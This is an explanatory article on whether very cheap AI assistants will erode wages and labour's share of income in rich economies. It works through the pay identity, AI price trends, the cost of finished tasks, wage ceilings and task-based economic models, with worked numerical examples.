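# Very cheap AI assistants and the wage and income structure of advanced economies

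## What does it mean for cheap AI to erode wages and incomes?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose artificial intelligence system that answers questions or carries out tasks on request, such as drafting a contract, fixing a computer program or replying to a customer's complaint. Companies sell these assistants by subscription or charge by use, often for a small fraction of what a person would earn for the same task. Economists disagree about how this will affect people who live on their pay. Most of the debate concerns the advanced economies, the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) name for rich countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan.

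Two claims recur in the debate. The first is that firms will use cheap assistants for work they used to hire people to do, so money once spent on salaries will go to the owners of the machines, the software and the firms that use them. The second is that assistants will make goods and services so cheap that nearly everyone gains, including people whose salaries don't rise.

The same person often makes both claims. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that society must learn to manage "abundance", and that the balance of power between labour and capital changes if people find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned in October 2026 of a technology that could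 tilt the economy toward capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times' *A slow-moving tsunami* (2026). Three days later, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI "may raise growth, but it could also reduce labor income".

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two rival scenarios. In one, most workers share the gains from AI, and in the other, the gains go mainly to a small group of firms and investors. The scenarios conflict as predictions about who ends up richer, but the underlying claims concern different quantities, a share and a total, and both can come true in the same economy.

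### The terms

The real wage is pay adjusted for prices, so it measures what pay can buy. If a nurse's salary rises 3% in a year when prices rise 5%, her real pay falls by about 2%.

Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If four bakers make 400 loaves a day, and 480 after the bakery installs a better oven, daily productivity has risen from 100 loaves per baker to 120.

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for their work, including benefits. If a café has £1,000 left after paying its suppliers and spends £600 of it on staff, its labour share is 60%.

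The capital share is the rest, in this case the café's other £400. It includes more than profit. *The compensation-productivity gap* (Fleck, Glaser and Sprague, 2011), a study by economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), also lists interest, certain taxes and depreciation, which is the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out. Depreciation could matter a good deal with AI, because chips go out of date quickly and some of what looks like owners' income only pays for replacing them.

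The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. A household that replaces most of its butter with margarine when butter becomes more expensive has a high elasticity of substitution between the two. The elasticity between left and right shoes is very low, because nobody buys extra left shoes when right shoes become more expensive.

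When wages rise relative to the cost of equipment, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example of very responsive firms, in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms use 20% more equipment relative to labour, an elasticity of about 2. If labour started with 60% of income and capital with 40%, capital's share rises to about 42%. If firms had used only 5% more equipment, an elasticity of about one half, capital's share would have fallen to about 39%, because the extra equipment would not have made up for its lower relative price.

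Most estimates for whole economies are well below 1, as Albrecht notes. The usual explanation is that machines need people. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel illustrate this with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to hold them and make hands more valuable when they are plentiful. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, they argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robots will end this, because such machines would not need people. Theirs is about the strongest version of the first claim: without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest when the change came, or to their heirs.

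### The pay identity

Much of the rest of the subject hangs on one equation:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

The labour share is total pay divided by total output, and output per worker is total output divided by the number of workers. Multiplying them cancels output and leaves total pay divided by the number of workers, which is average pay. Because the equation is true by definition, it always holds in any economy, whatever AI does, but it cannot explain why average pay changes. Fleck and her co-authors, who relate hourly pay to hourly output in the same way, call such relationships "definitional rather than causal". A forecast has to explain why the labour share and output per worker would each change.

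In a simple example, output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so average pay is 60. Automation then cuts the labour share to 54%.

| Case | Labour share | Output per worker | Average pay | Left for capital, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Share falls, output does not change | 54% | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Output rises just enough to protect pay | 54% | 111.1 | 60 | 51.1 |
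| Output rises 15% | 54% | 115 | 62.1 | 52.9 |

Output per worker has to rise 11.1% for pay to stay at 60 (60 divided by 0.54 is 111.1). If it rises 15%, as in the last row, pay reaches 62.1 and both claims are true. A larger share of income goes to owners, with capital income per worker up 32%, but the average worker is still 3.5% better off.

As labour's share of income falls, the growth needed to protect pay rises faster than the share falls. At a labour share of 45%, output per worker must be a third higher than at the start; at 30%, it must double. As the share approaches zero, the growth needed rises without limit. Albrecht's main objection to Trammell and Patel therefore matters. He argues that predicting a rising capital share is a much weaker claim than predicting one that reaches 100%, and requires far fewer assumptions. Capital's share could settle at 50%, 60% or even 70% of income,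 with people still earning wages.

Georgieva suggests that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. If output per worker in the advanced economies got the same boost, it would end the decade about 5% higher than it would have been without AI. That would be enough to keep average pay at its no-AI level if the labour share fell from 60% to roughly 57%. If the share fell to 54%, average pay would be about 5% below its no-AI level, though it might still be higher than today because of ordinary growth. "Erosion" can therefore mean a fall relative to either today's pay or the pay people would have had without AI, and a forecast of it is hard to check unless the forecaster states which baseline they are using.

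The identity also leaves out a gap between output and what pay can buy. Statisticians adjust output for the prices of what firms produce but adjust pay for the prices of what households consume, and these prices can rise at different rates. According to BLS's *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap*, real hourly pay in US business outside farming grew 1.13 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity between 2000 and 2015. The falling labour share accounted for 0.63 points of that and the difference in prices for 0.49.

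Fleck and her colleagues attribute part of the price gap to computers, which made up a larger share of what firms produced than of what families bought. As computers got cheaper, they therefore pulled down output prices more than consumer prices. AI could well have the same effect. If it mainly lowers the price of things that companies buy from one another, such as code and contract review, while rent and childcare cost the same as before, output per worker will rise faster than purchasing power. Abundance from AI will help households only if prices fall for the things they spend their money on.

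### Four outcomes that people run together

"AI is hurting workers" can mean that there are fewer jobs, that pay has dropped in some occupations, that the average wage has fallen, or that labour's share of income has fallen. Any one of these can happen without the others, and each requires different evidence.

The evidence on jobs is the share of working-age people in employment and the hours they work. Attributing a change to AI also requires comparing occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. Vacancies give an earlier but weaker signal, because a firm can stop advertising jobs without laying anyone off. In October 2026, Georgieva reported no apparent impact on the job market so far, but a decline of about 10% in employer demand in the most exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. These findings are compatible, because the first covers the whole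 job market and the second covers only hiring in some occupations in one region.

Lower pay in a particular occupation, such as translation or customer support, is hard to detect from average pay because the average depends on who still works in it. An office with five juniors on £30,000 and five seniors on £60,000 has average pay of £45,000. If the firm replaces the juniors with an AI assistant, the average rises to £60,000 although nobody has had a raise. Good evidence therefore follows the same people over time or compares people of similar age and experience.

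Pay and jobs can also move in opposite directions. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that vacancies asking for new AI skills offer higher wages. Yet in US regions with more demand for those skills, employment in occupations that AI can largely take over was 3.6% lower after five years, which data on advertised salaries alone would not show. Regions with more demand for AI skills differ from others in many ways, so the 3.6% gap is a correlation, and AI may not have caused all of it.

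A lower average wage would show up as a fall in economy-wide pay per hour, adjusted for consumer prices. This average can fall even if pay does not fall in any occupation, because displaced office workers may move to worse-paid jobs. It can also rise while people are suffering, since anyone who loses a job drops out of it. The pay identity describes pay per worker, so it also leaves out people without work.

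The labour share comes from the national accounts, the official statistics of a country's output and income. It falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay, even in a year when every single worker gets a raise. Nor does it distinguish between workers: *Estimating the US labor share*, a BLS guide to the measure, points out that a chief executive's pay counts as labour income just as a cleaner's does. And it moves with the business cycle. After the last six US recessions that the guide covers, the share fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average in the three quarters after the low point, as firms recovered before wages did. A dip of a point or so over a few quarters is therefore weak evidence of anything to do with AI. (The US share had been declining for years before AI assistants existed.)

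AI can reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, modelled AI adoption in the United Kingdom, where high earners are the most likely to hold jobs that AI can do. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything. In their baseline case, the Gini for wages fell by 1.73 points while the Gini for wealth rose by 7.18. Automation reduced the salaries of high earners, but they also owned most of the assets whose returns rose. The baseline assumes that AI only replaces workers. When the economists let it also make some workers more productive, wage inequality fell less or not at all, but wealth inequality still rose markedly.

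### Why the advanced economies

Earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine work on assembly lines and in back offices. AI assistants also affect writing, analysis and advice, which employ a far larger share of workers in rich countries than in poor ones. The standard estimate, from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, January 2024), is that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging market economies and 26% in low-income countries. Among the countries studied in more detail, the share was almost 70% in the United Kingdom and 26% in India.

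The IMF economists counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median for overlap between the abilities it requires and what AI applications do. They then assessed how well its setting protects it from automation, for instance because mistakes are grave or because people want a human to be responsible. Judges are highly exposed, but society is unlikely to let a machine hand down rulings unsupervised, so AI would probably help them work faster. Clerical workers are also highly exposed and have much less protection. On this basis, the 60% divides into 27% of all jobs where AI is more likely to assist the worker and 33% where it is more likely to take over the tasks, which would probably reduce demand for labour and slow wage growth.

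The 60% figure is easy to misuse. It is a relative measure, based on ranking occupations against one another with the median as the cut-off, and not a forecast of job losses. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking and the 60% would stay the same. Georgieva was still quoting the figure in October 2026, after almost three years of very fast progress in AI. It helps locate the countries and occupations where effects should appear first, but it gives almost no information about how large those effects will be.

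The other reason for the focus on rich countries is that labour income is the largest component of their households' income, as Barr notes, and few families have much else to fall back on. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, and the top tenth hold 59%. In principle, a household could make up for lost wages as a shareholder, since the 52.9 in the last row of the table must go to someone. But according to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is in property, typically their own home.

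## How cheap is capable AI compared with a person's work?

AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. In November 2026 a million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, cost $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who earns $40 an hour and writes 500 words an hour would take 1,500 hours to write that many and would earn $60,000.

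Employers pay for finished work, and AI has cut the cost of that work by much less than a comparison of prices per word suggests. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as matching last year's best model on a set of exam questions, is falling very fast, probably by a factor of five to ten a year. The price of the best model, or of a finished task, follows no such trend and sometimes rises.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

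*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the cost of a fixed level of AI ability has changed. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, recovered from the Internet Archive, with records of how many tokens each model used on three tests: hard science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. Multiplying tokens by prices gives the cost of running a whole test, and the paper estimates how this cost changed over time for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, because a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

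The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions, 11.7-fold on mathematics and 4.7-fold on software. The software test looks most like paid work, but its figure rests on 13 price points, and the plausible range runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Better algorithms explain a roughly threefold fall in price each year. To isolate this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition leaves little room for a mark-up. They then removed the effect of hardware costs, which fell about 30% a year. Prices fell faster for better models, by 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science questions but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

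Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, earlier estimated a much faster fall in prices, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching the original GPT-4, from 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But the estimate compared prices per token and ignored how many tokens a model needs, which matters now that many models reason at length before they answer. It also covered the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

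Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate to a similar range. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve some 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

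At such rates, a high starting price doesn't protect a job for long. If the first AI that can do some piece of work does it for $50,000, the price after two years is $500 if it falls tenfold a year and $2,000 if it falls fivefold. Epoch AI sees reasons why the fall could slow. Very small models may never make good agents, and benchmarks probably overstate the ability of cheap models that companies have trained to imitate larger ones.

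List prices have fallen more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compiled 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into an economy tier (under $0.50 per million input tokens, the text a model reads), a mid tier (up to $5) and flagships (above $5). Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years, or falls of about 47% and 36% a year. The estimated half-life for flagship prices was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of their variation, so there was no steady trend. The estimates for the cheaper tiers are also imprecise, since time explained only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices.

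Du's rates of price decline are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues mainly because Du tracks a class of product whose quality keeps improving. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an economy model, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. GPT-4 had cost $30 per million less than two years earlier. Sorting models partly by price also hides some of the decline, since a model that gets cheap enough moves to a lower tier.

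### The price of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even though tokens were generally getting cheaper. Costs rose because small gains at the top can take far more computing. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the bill rises tenfold. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending, but spending made much less difference on mathematics and software.

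List prices for the strongest models have both risen and fallen. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, $50 for GPT-6 Astra at its launch and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has mostly cut its prices. It offered Claude Fable 5 at less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. With Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model in November 2026, it cut the price of a million input tokens from $10 to $8 and that of a million output tokens from $50 to $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 for input and $10 for output, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service.

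Open-weight models cost far less than the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, listed its V4 Pro model at $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens before it raised its prices in August 2026. Even at four times the earlier price, its output tokens would cost less than a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their strongest models.

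The price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost, because models differ in how many tokens they use. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, a review of AI pricing, OpenAI expected GPT-5.5's shorter answers to offset part of its higher price, but in real use it cost 49% to 92% more than its predecessor. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much per token as the model it replaced and also took more steps, which made it more expensive than Google's flagship on one set of tests. A model with a higher token price can also cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens, and OpenAI says that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

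### Agents and subscriptions

Much of the growth in token use comes from agents, which are AI assistants that work through many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor, before returning a result. Each step sends the whole conversation back to the model (Oz, *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*), so the number of tokens grows with roughly the square of the number of steps.

If each step adds 2,500 tokens, of which the model writes 500, then by step 40 the model is reading 100,000 tokens at a time and has read about 2 million in total. At Astra's prices, the reading would cost $16.40 and the writing 80 cents. Providers lower the reading cost by storing text the model has already read and charging less to reuse it. Astra charges $0.40 per million tokens for stored text instead of $8. With storage, the 40-step run costs about $2.60 and an 80-step run about $6.80.

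Subscriptions hide these costs from many users. A flat monthly fee worked for chat because people type slowly and take breaks. Heavy users paid much less than they would have paid by the token. Agents can run without breaks, so providers have begun to abandon flat fees. GitHub started moving Copilot, its coding assistant, to charges based on token use in June 2026. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* describes low-cost consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidised AI products, while the companies are under pressure to show profits. Firms benefit from the subsidy too, since 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans.

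Comparing a monthly subscription with a monthly salary therefore understates what AI work costs to supply. Axios does not estimate the subsidy, so it is hard to say by how much. But for many tasks the AI bill is a small part of the total cost.

### What a finished task costs

Someone has to check the AI's work, and someone has to redo it when it's wrong. A simple formula includes both:

cost of a finished task = cost of the AI run + checking time × wage + failure rate × cost of doing the task by hand

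For example, a person earning $40 an hour might do a task in two hours, at a cost of $80. An agent attempts the same task for $3, and a person spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $10. In 30% of cases the result is unusable and the person does the whole task by hand, which adds an average of $24 (30% of $80). The average total is $37. The table shows how this total changes when one factor at a time improves.

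| Case | AI run | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | – | $80 | 120 min |
| With AI | $3 | $10 | $24 | $37 | 51 min |
| AI ten times cheaper | $0.30 | $10 | $24 | $34.30 | 51 min |
| Checking takes half as long | $3 | $5 | $24 | $32 | 44 min |
| Failures fall to 10% | $3 | $10 | $8 | $21 | 27 min |

A tenfold cut in the price of AI would save $2.70 and take a year or more at the rates above. Cutting the failure rate to 10% would save $16, almost six times as much. Wages make up $34 of the $37 cost, so even free AI would save only $3. Further savings must come mainly from using less human time, so the reliability of AI matters more for workers than its price.

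The formula also shows why firms may tolerate much higher prices. Nitta and Tanabe (2026), in *The Rise of Agentic AI and the Polarization of AI Costs*, observe that companies increasingly compare AI with a human worker instead of with a software tool, which makes a high price easier to justify. In the example the firm would break even at $46 a run, some fifteen times the actual price. (How AI companies and their customers split that gap depends on market power.)

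AI still fails on far more than 10% of larger jobs, but failure rates are falling quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects an AI can complete to an acceptable standard. Anthropic reports scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. At the older model's 82% failure rate, the task in the example would cost about $79, hardly less than doing it by hand. At the newer model's 59%, it would cost about $60. These figures illustrate the effect of better models but don't estimate the cost of ordinary office work, because freelance projects are harder than most two-hour tasks.

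Cheap runs also let a firm try again before it gives the task to a person. One retry lowers the cost from $37 to about $24 if the second attempt is independent of the first. If the AI fails again on exactly the same tasks, the cost rises to about $41. According to The Decoder, a firm can run the same job four or five times on a low-priced model such as DeepSeek's and still pay less, but rework soon cancels the savings if the results are poor.

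The simple formula leaves out mistakes that the checker misses. If one task in fifty goes out with an error that costs $500 to fix, that adds $10 per task, more than three times the cost of the run. The cost of errors could be much higher in legal or medical work, and firms would then spend longer on checking.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. At $3 a run, paying this way would save the firm in the example only 90 cents per task, because nearly all the cost of a failure is the human time spent repairing it. It would matter much more for long agent runs, where a failed attempt can itself be expensive.

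### When firms stop at partial automation

Firms can also give AI only part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled this choice for computer vision (AI that interprets images). In their model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to build. A more accurate system saves more human time, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system saves 80% of the human time. Raising that to 91% takes four times as much data, five times as much training and a model twenty times larger. The firm stops improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the wages it saves, and people do the remaining work.

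Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in US occupations, using data on wages and firm sizes and a survey of 3,778 experts. If each firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for visual work that AI could technically do, because most firms are too small to recover the cost of development. Partial automation accounts for 8.4% and full automation for 2.4%. If a single provider built each system for the whole economy, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8% of that pay.

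They conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but this last figure suggests otherwise. It is an upper limit because it assumes that every firm doing a task can use the same system. Shared systems are still the better comparison for AI assistants, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already spread development costs over all their customers. If people keep part of the work, the reason will more likely be the cost of checking the AI's work and redoing failures, which recurs with every task and doesn't shrink when more firms share a model.

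The difficulty of a task also affects how much of it AI takes on. In the model, with systems shared across an industry, AI replaces 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, nearly all of it through full automation, because they sort images into only a few categories. Zoologists may have to tell apart more than 250 species, and AI replaces about 6% of their time, all of it through partial automation. The study covers only computer vision, which even with full sharing would be worth using for tasks that account for less than 4% of all US pay. It also holds wages and the amount of work fixed, so it estimates which tasks firms would automate but not how pay would change.

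### Why spending rises as prices fall

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen sharply after the Watt steam engine reduced the coal needed for each job, because cheaper power made many more uses worthwhile. AI spending has followed the same pattern, known as the Jevons effect. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the quantity, the total bill is 2.75 times as large.

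Cheaper tokens were not the only cause. Bain's analysts also point to companies upgrading to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to agents, which use more tokens per request and encourage teams to ask for larger tasks. Better models would have attracted more use even at the old prices, so the figures overstate how strongly firms respond to price alone.

Some companies' AI bills are now large compared with pay. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, which would buy about 37 hours of work at $40 an hour. Among customers of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, the most AI-intensive 1% of firms spend about $7,200 per employee a month, according to Roytburg, which would buy about 180 hours at the same wage, more than a full-time month. These firms are extreme cases, but they show that AI bills can be high even when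 tokens are cheap.

The rise may have slowed over the summer of 2026. In Ramp's data, the average price customers paid fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Part of the drop came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut for its small GPT-5.6 Luna model, and the rest came from customers choosing cheaper models. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. In August the top 1% of firms also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. A single month proves little, but it suggests that the Jevons effect has limits, and that lower prices can reduce a firm's bill when it starts to doubt that extra use is worth the money.

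The Jevons effect can also apply to the work itself. In the two-hour example, each task takes 51 minutes of human time instead of 120, so total human hours hold steady only if firms want about 2.4 times as many tasks done at the lower cost.

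## How does a cheap substitute set a worker's wage?

Even if firms want 2.4 times as many tasks done and total hours hold steady, the pay for each hour can fall. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company processes ten claims an hour, and an AI assistant, with someone checking its work, processes them equally well for $2 each. A firm that pays the handler $25 an hour spends $2.50 per claim and would save 50 cents by switching. At $20 an hour it would save nothing. Contracts and the trouble of changing systems can delay the switch, but the wage can't stay above $20 for long:

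wage ceiling = items a person completes per hour × cost per item with AI

The cost per item of using AI includes checking its work and redoing failures. It also depends on what AI companies charge, which can exceed their own costs, so weak competition between them would keep the wage ceiling higher.

The ceiling that AI puts on wages applies even if few people lose their jobs. If every handler who used to earn $30 accepts $20, firms have little reason to buy AI, and pay falls by a third while surveys find almost nobody using it. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect on pay. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of firms that automate too much, falling wages slow automation by reducing what firms save from it, but in the extreme case the people who keep their jobs earn little more than the cost of the machines that would replace them.

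Handlers' other options limit how far their pay can fall. If they could earn $22 an hour driving delivery vans, most would leave at $20 and AI would take over the claims. So the same technology can lower pay where workers have no better-paid alternative and eliminate jobs where they do. It has no effect where pay is already below the ceiling. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) similarly found that only countries with high productivity, where labour is usually expensive, adopt labour-saving machines.

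The ceiling is lower if the handlers do the checking themselves. Suppose the $2 covers 50 cents for the AI and $1.50 for three minutes of a checker who earns $30 an hour. If handlers earning $20 an hour do the checking instead, it costs $1, so the claim costs $1.50 and the ceiling drops to $15. At that wage checking costs even less, so the ceiling keeps falling until it settles at $10, where a claim costs $1 with or without AI. Hardly anyone would process claims by hand for $10 an hour. The remaining handlers would all be checkers, and their pay would depend on how many claims need checking and how many people can do it.

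### Tasks go to the cheaper input

Economists extend this reasoning to the whole economy with the task model, in which production is a set of tasks and firms give each one to whichever input does it more cheaply. In the version in Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), firms combine routine work, which follows explicit rules, with nonroutine work, which doesn't. Computers can fully replace people in routine work, so routine pay equals the price of the computing that could do the same work. Cheaper routine work also makes nonroutine work more productive. If the two kinds of work have equal weight in production, a 10% fall in the price of computing lowers routine pay by 10% and raises nonroutine pay by about 11%. Some people who can do both then switch to nonroutine work.

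US data on the content of jobs fit this pattern. Autor and colleagues found that from the 1970s routine work declined and nonroutine analysis and communication grew, at every level of education and mostly in industries that computerised quickly. They measured tasks, not wages, so their findings support the prediction about who does what but don't test the wage ceiling. Their 2003 examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, and they noted that very few computer programs could form a persuasive argument. AI assistants don't need explicit rules, so the ceiling now applies to many tasks that the researchers considered beyond computers.

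Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, arrange an industry's tasks in a line, with machines doing everything up to a certain point and people doing the rest. When automation moves that point, demand for workers falls because machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect), but it also rises because cheaper production lets the economy produce and buy more, including things that still need people (the productivity effect). New tasks, such as database design in the computer age, extend the line at the human end and add to the demand for workers.

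The productivity effect depends on how much automation saves. If handlers cost $2.05 a claim and AI costs $2, the handlers lose the work and the economy saves 5 cents a claim. If AI costs 10 cents, they lose the same work but the economy saves $1.95. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with small savings, such as automated customer service, "so-so" technology. They consider it the more dangerous kind because it displaces people without creating much new demand. Cheaper AI is therefore better for workers in general but worse for the handlers who stay, whose wage ceiling drops to $1 an hour when AI costs 10 cents a claim.

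The balance between displacement and new tasks has shifted against workers since the 1980s. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70% a year and new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain, attributing falls to automation and rises to new tasks. Anything else that reduced an industry's labour share would therefore also count as automation.

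When machines displace workers in one industry, demand for workers overall does not necessarily fall. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the economy still rose, because activity moved to industry, which was more labour-intensive and where labour's share of income grew from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

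In *Automation*, a review of the task model, Restrepo (2023) concludes that automation lowers displaced workers' real wages only if they cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. Industrial robots nearly meet both conditions. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages across the United States by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points.

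### When people have to build the AI

In Autor and colleagues' model, the price of computing falls for reasons outside the model. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, add the people who make AI, who could be doing other useful work. Their model has three kinds of worker:

- **Substitutable workers** do things that AI can do equally well, such as customer service, routine coding or translation. They can also help build AI, for example by testing it.
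- **Builders**, whom the paper calls complementary workers, include machine learning engineers and software architects. They can build AI or work elsewhere, and AI replaces them in neither place.
- **Other workers**, such as nurses and managers, don't build AI and AI doesn't replace them, but they benefit from using it.

The amount of AI the economy makes depends on the productivity of AI production, A, and on the labour that goes into it:

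AI output = A × (substitutable hours)^(1−α) × (builder hours)^α

Here α is the weight of builders in AI production. The rest of the economy makes goods and services from three inputs: builders, other workers, and a pool of substitutable work in which one unit of AI counts the same as one hour of human work.

When α = 0.5, there are equal numbers of each kind of worker, and each input has a weight of one third in final goods, everyone earns the same before AI. An hour of a builder's time and an hour of a substitutable worker's time then produce A units of AI, which replace A hours of substitutable work. Those two hours are equally paid, so building AI is profitable only when A is above 2. As A rises further, substitutable workers move into building AI, and at A = 2√3 (about 3.46) none are left producing final goods. The paper gives the same two thresholds for these values.

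Between the thresholds, the builders' wage relative to the substitutable wage follows from two conditions. Firms use both AI and substitutable workers, so the two must cost the same:

substitutable wage = price of AI

Competition between AI producers keeps the price of AI equal to the cost of making it. If the producers use the cheapest mix of labour, that cost is:

price of AI = (substitutable wage)^(1−α) × (builder wage)^α ÷ (A × Φ)

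Φ is a constant equal to α^α × (1−α)^(1−α), or 0.5 when α is 0.5. Replacing the price of AI with the substitutable wage and rearranging gives:

builder wage ÷ substitutable wage = (A × Φ)^(1/α)

At A = 3, builders earn 1.5 squared, or 2.25, times as much as substitutable workers. The recipe for AI is consistent with this ratio. If substitutable workers earn 1 and builders 2.25, the cheapest mix is 2.25 substitutable hours for each builder hour, which costs 4.5 and produces 3 × √2.25 = 4.5 units of AI. Hiring people for 4.5 hours of substitutable work would cost the same. Jackson and Kanik's separate formulas for each group's wage also give a ratio of 2.25 at A = 3, with substitutable workers receiving 20.5% of output and builders 46.2%.

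The table shows each group's pay, with pay before AI set at 100, as calculated from the paper's equations.

| AI productivity (A) | Builder wage ÷ substitutable wage | Substitutable workers | Builders | Other workers (and total output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (AI begins) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 79 | 124 | 102 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 65 | 146 | 105 |
| 3.46 (transition ends) | 3 | 55 | 165 | 110 |
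| 20.8 | 3 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Other workers' pay rises in proportion to output. Substitutable workers lose 45% of their pay by the end of the transition, although the economy has grown by 10%. After that, all of them work in AI production, so they no longer compete with AI for the same task, and their pay grows with output again. But A must rise another sixfold before their pay returns to its original level. If A doubled every year, their pay would fall for less than ten months and then take more than two and a half years to recover.

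The recovery depends on AI not being able to replace substitutable workers in AI production. Jackson and Kanik also consider a version in which it can. The transition then never ends, and the gap between the two wages grows without limit. Under the same equations, when A reaches 20.8, substitutable workers would earn about 6% of their original pay instead of all of it.

The wage ratio doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. If a retraining programme turns substitutable workers into builders, builders' pay falls. This makes AI cheaper, which lowers substitutable workers' pay in the same proportion. Retraining still helps the people who move, since they then earn the higher wage, but it doesn't change the ratio. The ratio is fixed only during the transition, and a large change in the size of the groups would move the transition's start and end. Jackson and Kanik show that the result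 also holds for other production formulas, provided AI and substitutable workers remain interchangeable.

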